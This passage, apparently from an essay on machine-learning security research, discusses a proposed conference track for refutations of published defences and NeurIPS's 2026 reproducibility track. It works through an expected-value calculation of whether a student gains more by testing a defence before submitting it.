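The proposal relies partly on anecdotes, as its authors acknowledge. Several of these authors have written refutations that would have suited such a track. NeurIPS published the proposal as a position paper in 2025, but neither NeurIPS nor the other two main conferences appears to have created the track by December 2026.

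NeurIPS took a smaller step by making the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began at ICLR 2018, an official track of its 2026 conference. TMLR must first accept a paper, and a committee then checks whether it suits the track. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* says that failed reproductions are just as valuable as successful ones, and that the field's usual emphasis on novelty doesn't reward this kind of work. The announcement doesn't mention links to the original papers or a formal right of reply.

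A refutations track would mainly help people who attack other researchers' defences, and they already do fairly well. It could help careful defenders indirectly, if the risk of a public refutation made careless testing less attractive. The earlier example of a student with an untested defence gives a rough idea of how strong that risk would have to be. Without a strong test, the student's paper has a 30% chance of acceptance, and the defence has an 80% chance of being broken. Let q be the share of broken published defences that someone refutes, and suppose that a refutation wipes out everything the student gained from the paper. Skipping the test is then worth

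30% × (1 − 0.8 × q)

as much as an acceptance that nobody overturns. Testing first gives a 9.4% chance of acceptance. The two are equal when q is about 0.86, so the track would have to catch roughly six in seven broken defences before testing became the better choice. In practice the share would have to be even higher, because a refutation that comes two years later won't take away a job the paper has already helped the student to get. If a refutation wiped out only half of the paper's value, even catching every broken defence would not be enough.
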